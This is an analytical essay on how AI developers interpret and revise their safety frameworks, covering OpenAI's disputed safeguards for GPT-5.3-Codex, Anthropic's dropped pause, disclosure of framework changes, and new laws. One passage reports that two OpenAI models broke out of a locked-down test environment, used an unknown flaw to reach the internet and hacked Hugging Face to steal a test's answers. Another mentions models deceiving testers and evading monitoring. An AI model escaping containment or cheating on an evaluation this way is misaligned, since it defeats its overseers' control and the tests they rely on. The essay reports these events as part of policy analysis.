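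The argument was about which safeguards OpenAI's framework requires once a model reaches High capability in cybersecurity. The framework has a table that lists risks in one column and safeguards in another. In the High cybersecurity row, one entry in the safeguards column calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when OpenAI uses such a model internally on a large scale. These safeguards are for a model that acts against its developer's wishes, for instance by deceiving its testers. The entry doesn't mention autonomy, but the risk column does, in a sentence about models that could get past OpenAI's own monitoring. That sentence begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning an ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

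The Midas Project relied on the safeguards column, alleging that OpenAI had triggered the requirement without putting the misalignment safeguards in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The system card partly supports the allegation. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact. It acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, in which OpenAI explains why its safeguards are sufficient.

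OpenAI relied on the risk column. It conceded in a note in the system card that the framework's wording "is ambiguous" and could suggest that the safeguards applied "regardless of long range autonomy capabilities". It wrote that the "intended meaning" was that a model needs the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It promised to make this more explicit in later versions.

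OpenAI's reading makes some sense. The only misalignment risk in that row involves an autonomous model, so a company might see no reason to guard against it in a model that can't act alone for long. But OpenAI put the autonomy condition in one column and left it out of the next. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make in a Safeguards Report to show that a misaligned model couldn't do severe harm. OpenAI would have had little reason to list it there if lack of autonomy removed the need for the safeguards. This suggests OpenAI should have written the report and made its argument about autonomy in it.

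The framework's passage on long-range autonomy is harder to interpret. It calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical "in any of the Tracked Categories". This could apply to every such model, or only to those that are also capable of long-range autonomy.

At least one reader shared the Midas Project's interpretation before the dispute began. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a summary posted on LessWrong in April 2025, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability, but added "probably". After the release, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode called the passage unambiguous, as did Zvi Mowshowitz in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (2026). These readers all follow AI safety closely and often criticize the companies, and nobody surveyed neutral readers on how they interpreted the table.

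Mowshowitz also argued that OpenAI had broken its promise even as OpenAI itself interpreted it. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability.

| Reading | The safeguards apply to a model with High cyber capability if | Did they apply to GPT-5.3-Codex? |
|---|---|---|
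| Midas Project | the company uses it internally on a large scale | Yes |
| OpenAI | it also has long-range autonomy | No, according to OpenAI's tests |
| Mowshowitz's alternative | nobody has ruled out long-range autonomy | Yes |

The last two readings require evidence about autonomy, and OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test of autonomy. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line, and on its own experts' judgement. The other evidence in the system card is mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the security firm Irregular found that the model couldn't solve any of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

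California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and forbids them to make misleading statements about their compliance. The Midas Project therefore accused OpenAI of breaking the law, in what would be a first test of SB 53. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". The state Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle this kind of dispute before a company releases the model.

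### The halt at "Critical"

Five months later, OpenAI faced questions about the strictest promise in its framework, which was to halt development if the Critical threshold was met. In July 2026 it disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a locked-down test environment, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes several experts who thought the incident met the Critical threshold.

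A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models crossed the threshold on a plain reading, but acknowledged that the phrase "all severity levels" was open to dispute. The breach might not have involved the most serious kinds of flaw, and one company's servers are not "many" systems. The second description fits better, since the models attacked a real company for days without human direction. OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face wasn't a hardened target or that the strategy wasn't novel. OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. It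 said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

The halt may also be weaker than it sounds. It lasts until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, so read literally, OpenAI could resume work once it had written them down. A separate passage requires safeguards during the development of Critical models. But OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model", which gave outsiders notice that the wording of the halt might change before then.

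The incident also revived the February dispute. Models that had worked alone for days seemed to have long-range autonomy, so Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. Nolan's July article refers to the earlier complaint but doesn't mention a ruling or a fine.

### The ABM Treaty

OpenAI's critics think it loosened a promise without changing the wording. The Reagan administration did much the same in 1985 with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. In Article V, each country promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" such defences if they were based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

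In 1983 President Reagan launched a research programme on missile defence that included lasers and other weapons in space. American officials had generally understood Article V to rule out testing such weapons. In October 1985 Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, announced on television that the treaty allowed it.

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, based the new reading mainly on two passages. The treaty defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. If this is a complete list, Article V covers only the technology of 1972 and doesn't cover lasers. Under an agreed statement attached to the treaty, the two sides will discuss limits on any future systems based on "other physical principles." Sofaer argued that they would have had no need to discuss limits on systems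 they had already banned.

His opponents replied that "currently" makes the list an illustration. The treaty let each side keep a small number of fixed defences on land, and they argued that the agreed statement prevented either side from replacing those with lasers before the two had talked, and had nothing to do with weapons in space.

The Soviet government rejected the new reading, and so did Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators. Within days the administration announced that the broad reading was legally correct but that its programme would stay within the narrow one. Most people couldn't check who was right because the negotiating record was secret. Senator Sam Nunn had access to it, and in March 1987 he concluded that neither the record nor what officials had told the Senate in 1972 justified the broad reading. Congress then withheld money for tests that would violate the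 narrow reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993.

In both cases, the party that made the pledge cited one part of a document to support a looser reading, and announced that reading when it needed it for a project. OpenAI's note appeared in the safety report for the model at issue. But Nunn could compare the new reading with testimony from 1972, and Congress controlled the budget. Outsiders have no record of what OpenAI's drafters meant in April 2025 and no control over its spending.

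To prevent another reinterpretation, senators added a condition when they approved the INF Treaty in 1988. It required the United States to interpret the treaty as the president and the Senate had both understood it at the time. A company could do something similar by publishing a few example cases, with its rulings, alongside its framework. A case about a model with High cyber capability and no long-range autonomy would have settled the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex in advance.

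### Changes that developers don't mention

Developers also edit their frameworks. Reporters noticed at once when Google deleted its list of forbidden applications in 2025, but readers can easily miss one changed sentence in a long document. Zhu studied how often developers tell readers about such changes. The study covers the 12 developers that published frameworks after the Seoul summit and traces 710 instances of a commitment across 12 pairs of consecutive versions.

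A change counts as material if it affects a commitment's scope, trigger, actor, strength, consequence or what the developer must disclose. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn about the change. Eight of the 12 pairs came with an account, and those eight pairs contained 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 118 of these changes and were only partly informative about another 134, typically naming the area that had changed but not whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker.

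Strict rate: (118 + 134) / 392 ≈ 64%

Lenient rate: 118 / 392 ≈ 30%

The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of its revisions.

A few words can matter a lot, as in Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Version 2.0 of its framework described progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and DeepMind's announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened".

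Suppose researchers agree on a measure of AI progress, and that it rose by 10 points a year from 2020 to 2024, by 18 in 2025 and by 24 in 2026.

| Years that count as "historical" | Average points a year | Progress in 2026 compared with that |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2024 (the old wording) | 10 | 2.4 times as fast |
| 2020–2025 | 11.3 | 2.1 times |
| 2024–2025 | 14 | 1.7 times |
| 2025 | 18 | 1.3 times |

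With the old wording, an outsider could point out that progress had more than doubled, but DeepMind could now compare 2026 with 2025 and argue that 1.3 times isn't substantial. The historical rate also rises as AI speeds up research, so the threshold becomes harder to reach.

Zhu's coding does not depend only on the doubling, which a critic could call a mere illustration because it was introduced with "e.g." The study's rules generally ignore changes to illustrations, but DeepMind also dropped the fixed years, which were not an illustration. In the same sentence, DeepMind narrowed the threshold from a model that "can or has been" used to accelerate research to one that "has been", so it could now have a model capable of this without crossing the threshold.

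Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments in all 12 pairs, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share falls to 48% if the 173 new commitments are included. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others. Without those changes, the 75% would be 70%.

Under the strict measure, developers were silent about 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. Under the lenient measure, the gap almost disappears (33% and 30%). So developers mentioned the affected area about as often in both cases, but they were less likely to make a weakening clear than a strengthening.

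These numbers depend on a lot of judgement. Claude models did the first round of coding and most of the checks, and Claude's maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. Zhu was the only human coder, wrote the rules and settled the disputed cases. On whether a developer had announced a change, two other Claude models agreed with the final codes at about 0.6 on a score that, like kappa, corrects for chance. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. During the checks, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. Counting changed sections of a framework instead of single commitments also lowers the rates, to 49% and 20%. The finding that developers leave many changes unclear seems fairly solid, but the share they don't mention at all is much less certain.

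The most reliable account was a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic published redlines for five of its revisions. Zhu traced one of them in full and found five material changes, all marked. Readers who relied on Anthropic's two written summaries would have missed two of the five under the strict measure. Readers of a redline still have to work out which edits matter.

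Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version number. In March 2025, Meta replaced its version 1.1 with a text, also labeled 1.1, that no longer covered models that only match the most advanced existing ones. Two people could therefore quote "version 1.1" accurately and still disagree about whether it covered a certain model.

### Anthropic's pause

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that if a model needed a set of protections called the ASL-3 Security Standard, it would not train other models as capable as that one until the protections were in place. If a model turned out to be that capable during training, Anthropic would pause. It dropped this promise in version 3.0, in February 2026. This was its biggest change, and Anthropic announced it openly.

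Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". To verify the pledge, an outsider now needs to know what competitors are about to develop and what Anthropic believes about its lead, as well as the facts about Anthropic's model and security that they needed before.

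Anthropic said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" and set out separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. Gallagher quotes two further explanations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under that pressure, but outsiders can't check this by rerunning the company's internal tests. If the people who decide whether a model is dangerous also bear the consequences of a pause, a strict pledge may lead them to test leniently.

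Anthropic explained at length why it removed the pause, but it explained the other changes in version 3.0 much less completely. Of 86 material changes, Zhu counted 58 as silent under the strict measure and 27 under the lenient one. Anthropic didn't mention, for example, that it had removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It had also promised a full assessment whenever a model performed notably better on dangerous tasks, which it defined as a fourfold increase in a measure called effective compute. Its announcement described new risk reports every three to six months but didn't mention that the fourfold trigger was gone.

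Two months earlier, Anthropic's policy had come first in a comparison of 12 frameworks, with a score of 34%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, and most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development.

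The standard was demanding for such a young industry. The scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, and they go out of date when the text changes. Anthropic's 34% was for an earlier text that promised a pause, so it doesn't apply to version 3.0.

### What the laws require

Several governments now regulate how companies revise these texts. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, as Zhu notes. The law doesn't require the developer to list the changes or announce them in advance. A company could apparently loosen its framework on 1 March, release a model the next day and publish the new text on 31 March. Until then, outsiders would be comparing the model with the outdated framework.

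A company could prevent this by adding a clause to its framework:

> The version in force on the day we begin training a model applies to that model for as long as we use it. We will publish every change 60 days before it takes effect, with a redline and a list of the commitments it weakens.

An outsider would then need only the date when training began, which the company could publish with each model.

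New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its rules on revisions largely follow California's. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires more detail. Signatories must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months and give the EU's AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog that explains how and why the text changed. A line such as "we made the safeguard requirements less prescriptive" could satisfy this without identifying any commitment. The public may see even less, because the code requires signatories to publish only a summary, and only where necessary to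 assess or reduce the risks.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. The rule in California's SB 53 doesn't seem to have made revisions clearer so far. The strict rate was 60% for the three pairs completed before the law took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards, though eight pairs are too few to show the law's effect.

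SB 53 leaves lawsuits to the Attorney General and caps fines at $1 million per violation, which Gallagher compares with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. Mowshowitz complains that SB 53 punishes a company for making good commitments and admitting that it didn't meet them. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. If California sued over GPT-5.3-Codex, a judge would have to decide what OpenAI's table means, and the ruling would guide other companies.

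Illinois, unlike California and New York, will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. The law, signed in July 2026, is the first in any American state to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under the EU code, outside evaluators generally test the models, but those tests don't show whether a developer followed its framework. An annual audit could have covered the misalignment safeguards that OpenAI left out, though perhaps months after the release.

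An audit's value also depends on which document the auditor uses. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them, and expects that Anthropic would easily pass an audit against it. Anthropic publishes a changelog for the framework, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the three earlier versions from its website, so readers can't check whether the changelog is accurate.

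## Whether precision can weaken a pledge

Critics of precise pledges fear that when drafters make a promise easy to check, they often end up with something as thin as Anthropic's compliance framework. Their argument has four premises:

1. Exact wording shows everyone where the line is.
2. People who want the forbidden thing then build something just outside the line.
3. Technology changes while the text stays the same.
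4. A vague pledge covers harms that nobody foresaw.

If all this is true, a promise not to build "dangerous weapons" might prevent more harm than a list of forbidden weapons, even though outsiders could check only the list.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a precise command a rule and a vague one a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by timing, since lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards.

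From December 1995, Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars, and drivers only had to keep to a "reasonable and proper" speed. An officer ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 mph but couldn't say what speed would have been acceptable. In 1998 the state's supreme court struck the standard down as too vague, and the next year the legislature set a limit of 75 mph on the main highways.

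Exact wording does show people where the line is, but they often need to know that to comply. If a company's engineers can't tell what its pledge forbids, the cautious ones will avoid harmless work and the bold ones will go ahead with work that may be forbidden. Kaplow similarly argues that people are more likely to obey a law when they can easily find out what it requires.

A rule costs more to write, because someone has to work through the hard cases first. A standard costs more each time someone applies it. In a simplified version of Kaplow's argument, the rule is cheaper overall if

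*n* > (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*)

Here *n* is the number of cases, *R* and *S* are the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and *r* and *s* are the costs of applying each once. Suppose a robot maker pays $200,000 for a detailed definition of "weapon" or $20,000 for a vague one. Deciding whether an order breaches the pledge then costs $1,000 with the detailed definition and $10,000 with the vague one.

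180,000 / 9,000 = 20 orders

A company that reviews 100 doubtful orders a year would recover the extra cost in about ten weeks. A laboratory with the same costs and one doubtful experiment a year would need 20 years, so it may do better to let a committee decide each case.

A company has less reason to pay for clear wording in a voluntary pledge than this calculation suggests, because journalists, customers and campaigners do much of the interpreting at their own expense. A vague pledge may also never get a settled meaning, since few corporate pledges reach a judge.

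### Building just outside the line

People do build just outside exact limits. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the total tonnage of each navy's destroyers but exempted ships of 600 tons or less. Japan designed torpedo boats to fit under 600 tons and gave them so many weapons that one, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes observe that "precision generates loopholes" and give the American tax code as an example.

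But vague limits have the same problem. In SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to convert launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones. They couldn't agree on what "heavy" meant, so the Americans said unilaterally that it meant any missile significantly larger than the largest existing light one. The Soviets didn't accept this, and soon deployed the SS-19, which was about 50% larger than the light missile it replaced. American critics called this cheating, but they had no agreed definition to cite. The SALT II treaty of 1979 then defined a heavy missile as one heavier than the heaviest existing light missile, the SS-19, so the vague wording of SALT I had in effect let the Soviets choose the limit themselves.

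The harm from something that narrowly escapes a limit depends on what is being limited. A 599-ton warship is about as dangerous as a 601-ton one, but the treaty still made it harder to add a 1,500-ton destroyer. Similarly, the Grok model that scored just under xAI's limit on lying still lied often, but less than the one that exceeded it. Lists of names are easier to evade than numerical limits, because a chemist who changes a few atoms in a banned poison may get an unlisted chemical that is just as deadly.

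### Texts that go out of date

Numerical limits on training computation lose their value as algorithms improve. The Institute for Law and AI calls the general problem "governance misspecification" in an article summary that appears alongside *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*. A rule often relies on a proxy, an easily identified stand-in for the real danger. The rule can become useless or even harmful if it was drafted carelessly or if technology develops unexpectedly.

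The summary's examples of proxy terms are compute thresholds and "frontier AI". A compute threshold can go out of date, but anyone can see the number and argue that it is now too high. The meaning of "frontier AI" shifts as the technology advances, so a model can drop out of a pledge without becoming any safer, just because a rival has released a better one. This requires no edit to the text that outsiders could notice.

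Kaplow's comparison can account for this. If the robot maker has to rewrite its definition every two years at full price, it needs 20 doubtful orders in each two-year period, or ten a year, to justify the cost. Fast-moving technology is therefore a reason to write precise rules only for cases that come up often, and to set a date for revising them.

The argument's last premise, that a vague pledge covers unforeseen harms, rests on a confusion between vague and broad wording. "We will not build any machine that can fire a projectile" is broad, since it covers guns that nobody has invented, but readers would agree on most cases. "We will not build irresponsible machines" is vague, so if a new kind of gun caused unforeseen harm, a critic could say that the pledge covered it and the company could say that it didn't. Kaplow makes a related distinction between how detailed a law is and when someone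 decides what it means; a short rule can be as settled in advance as a long one.

### Treaties that are vague on purpose

Chayes and Chayes think that drafters often can't avoid ambiguity. Language is imprecise, negotiators can't foresee every case, and they put off some known issues because they can't resolve them in time. Chayes and Chayes believe that much of what looks like cheating is a dispute over the resulting ambiguities, in which both sides can hold a reasonable position.

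Chayes and Chayes also defend some vagueness as a good choice, because governments may not agree on anything more precise or may trust whoever will apply the text. They point out that the North Atlantic Treaty has lasted for decades with very general language. But the treaty's members had a shared enemy and met constantly, so they could keep working out what they owed each other. A company that publishes a pledge has no such relationship with the people who want to check it.

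In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection. She treats imprecision as one tool negotiators use to reach agreement between states that want different things. Another is reservations, which let a state opt out of particular clauses. Deliberate vagueness is hard to measure, because a vague clause doesn't show whether its drafters wanted it that way or ran out of time. Her research did find that only about half of international agreements have any provision for settling disputes, so a state that accepts vague wording often has nobody to appeal to when another state reads it differently.

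This explains why vague treaties exist, but it doesn't make them easier to verify. Governments that leave a word undefined to get a treaty signed postpone their disagreement, as the two superpowers did with "heavy".

### Novichok and the chemical schedules

The history of the Novichok nerve agents supports both sides of the argument. The Soviet Union began developing them in the 1970s. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, helped expose it in a Moscow newspaper in 1992 and went to jail for doing so. He also said some of the ingredients could be mistaken for those of ordinary farm chemicals. When governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, its schedules didn't include the Novichok agents.

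That omission mattered for inspections. Under the convention, a state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total and must declare the plants that make them. Neither rule applied to Novichoks. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all of its roughly 40,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, which included no Novichoks. Less than six months later, somebody used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy who had worked for Britain, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. They survived, but Dawn Sturgess died that summer after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it.

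Inspectors had spent 20 years checking a list that left out some of the deadliest agents in existence, which is strong evidence for critics of precision. But the convention's general purpose criterion already made it illegal to use an unlisted chemical to kill someone. Russia denied responsibility but didn't argue that the attack was legal because the agent was unlisted.

In November 2019, the convention's members changed its schedules for the first time, adopting one proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and another from Russia. The changes took effect in June 2020. Some of the new entries define a family of chemicals by a shared structure in which parts of the molecule can vary, so they also cover many chemicals that nobody has made.

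Even these entries had gaps. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found traces of a nerve agent in his blood. The agent resembled two of the new entries but wasn't on the schedules, so again only the general ban covered it.

Governments had a reason for waiting so long, since would-be poisoners can learn from a published list of nerve agents which molecules work. Mirzayanov printed the formulas in a book in 2008, and leaked cables show that Washington told its diplomats to avoid discussing the book. The critics leave out this risk of precision, which is greatest when the forbidden thing is easy to make from a description and smaller for a list of missiles.

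The Chemical Weapons Convention works better than either a list or a general ban would by itself. The list gives inspectors something definite to look for, and leaving a chemical off it doesn't make a weapon legal. Members can also change the schedules through a quicker procedure than the one for amending the treaty. A company could copy this arrangement:

> We will not make weapons of any kind. The annex names products that we always count as weapons, and each January an outside auditor will report whether we have made any of them. The pledge also covers weapons that the annex does not name. We may add to the annex at any time, but we will give a year's public notice before removing anything.

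The auditor could give a firm answer about the annex, while outsiders could still object to a weapon that nobody had thought to list. The notice period is there because companies can loosen a list as easily as they can extend it. The risk is that the company will present a clean audit of the annex as proof that it makes no weapons at all. People could have misread the OPCW's 2017 announcement about Russia in roughly the same way.

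### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations in September 2025. It urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026, but does not define those lines precisely. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. Two research and advocacy groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the campaign.

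The appeal's text doesn't name any red lines. The campaign lists ten examples on its website but says it doesn't endorse specific ones, because scientists and diplomats will have to define them. Readers could apply some of these examples much better than others.

| Example on the website | What readers could dispute |
|---|---|
| No AI authority to launch nuclear weapons | Little about the launch itself, more about which other command decisions are "critical" |
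| No AI for mass surveillance | How much surveillance is "mass" |
| No AI that can copy or "significantly" improve itself without human authorization | How much improvement is significant, and how general the authorization may be |
| No AI that manipulates large populations with persuasive skills beyond those of human experts | How to measure persuasion, and what counts as manipulation |

Outsiders would struggle to verify even the nuclear example, because governments keep their launch procedures secret.

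Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads CeSIA and was one of the two lead organizers, said in an online discussion that exact wording "must emerge from a dedicated negotiation process" and that putting a specific line in the text would probably have killed the project. Even the core team couldn't agree on wording, and he judged that some versions would have done more harm than good. That worry is reasonable. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse, and a ban on anything more capable would have stopped a great deal of useful work to prevent a danger that turned out to be small.

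The organizers made a similar choice when they left out the word "extinction", because most of the heads of state and organizations wouldn't have signed, and wrote about losing "meaningful human control" instead. Both decisions fit the trade-off described by Koremenos and by Chayes and Chayes, in which drafters accept less precision to get more signatures.

Critics answered that readers couldn't tell what they were endorsing. One of them argued that the appeal would mean about the same if it asked governments to regulate AI well. He made up some bad red lines, such as a ban on AI systems that threaten many people's jobs, and pointed out that nothing in the appeal distinguished these red lines from the examples on the website. He also expected trouble later, when signatories discovered they had wanted different things.

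Segerie replied that the appeal has some content, because it names the risks and asks for international prohibitions instead of more testing. He conceded that red lines on AI behaviour have a grey area, but thought governments could still pick a threshold, even an arbitrary one, as regulators do for the acceptable risk of an aircraft accident. A technical body could then define the details and update them as the science changed, which is close to how the chemical schedules work.

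Segerie has the better case if the appeal is just a request to start negotiating, since it then needn't contain the final wording. But in that case the signatures are good evidence only that 300 well-known people want binding limits on AI, not that any two of them would accept the same limit. The organizers could have learned more by attaching a few draft limits and letting people sign each one separately, or by asking signatories to sort hard cases into allowed and forbidden, as in the grey-zone method.

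The campaign has since tried to be more specific. By its own account, it held six workshops in five countries, and the same six areas of risk came up at each one, including loss of control, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. But agreement on subjects can leave their definitions unsettled. Negotiators have agreed for years that autonomous weapons are a subject to address, but not on which weapons count as autonomous.

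### The end-of-2026 deadline

By early December 2026, governments hadn't reached the agreement the appeal proposed. The campaign's own timetable made this likely. The appeal called for a working agreement by the end of the year, but the steps suggested on the website only had governments opening negotiations by then, through a UN resolution or a joint statement by ministers. If negotiations had begun in December, supporters could have called the campaign a success and critics a failure, each quoting the campaign's own words.

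On 7 September, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called on governments to agree on red lines for AI and set up independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Later that month, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

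Some of the governments and companies most willing to cooperate signed the Paris declaration of 9 November, promising to establish a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). But the declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA complained that it lacked teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

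Political opposition was probably a bigger obstacle than vague wording. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A government that objects to any international control is unlikely to sign even a well-drafted agreement. Still, governments could ignore the appeal without rejecting anything in particular, and a precise proposal would have forced them to say which limits they rejected.

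On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) mentions no specific prohibition in his request. His deadline falls almost 11 months after the one in the appeal.
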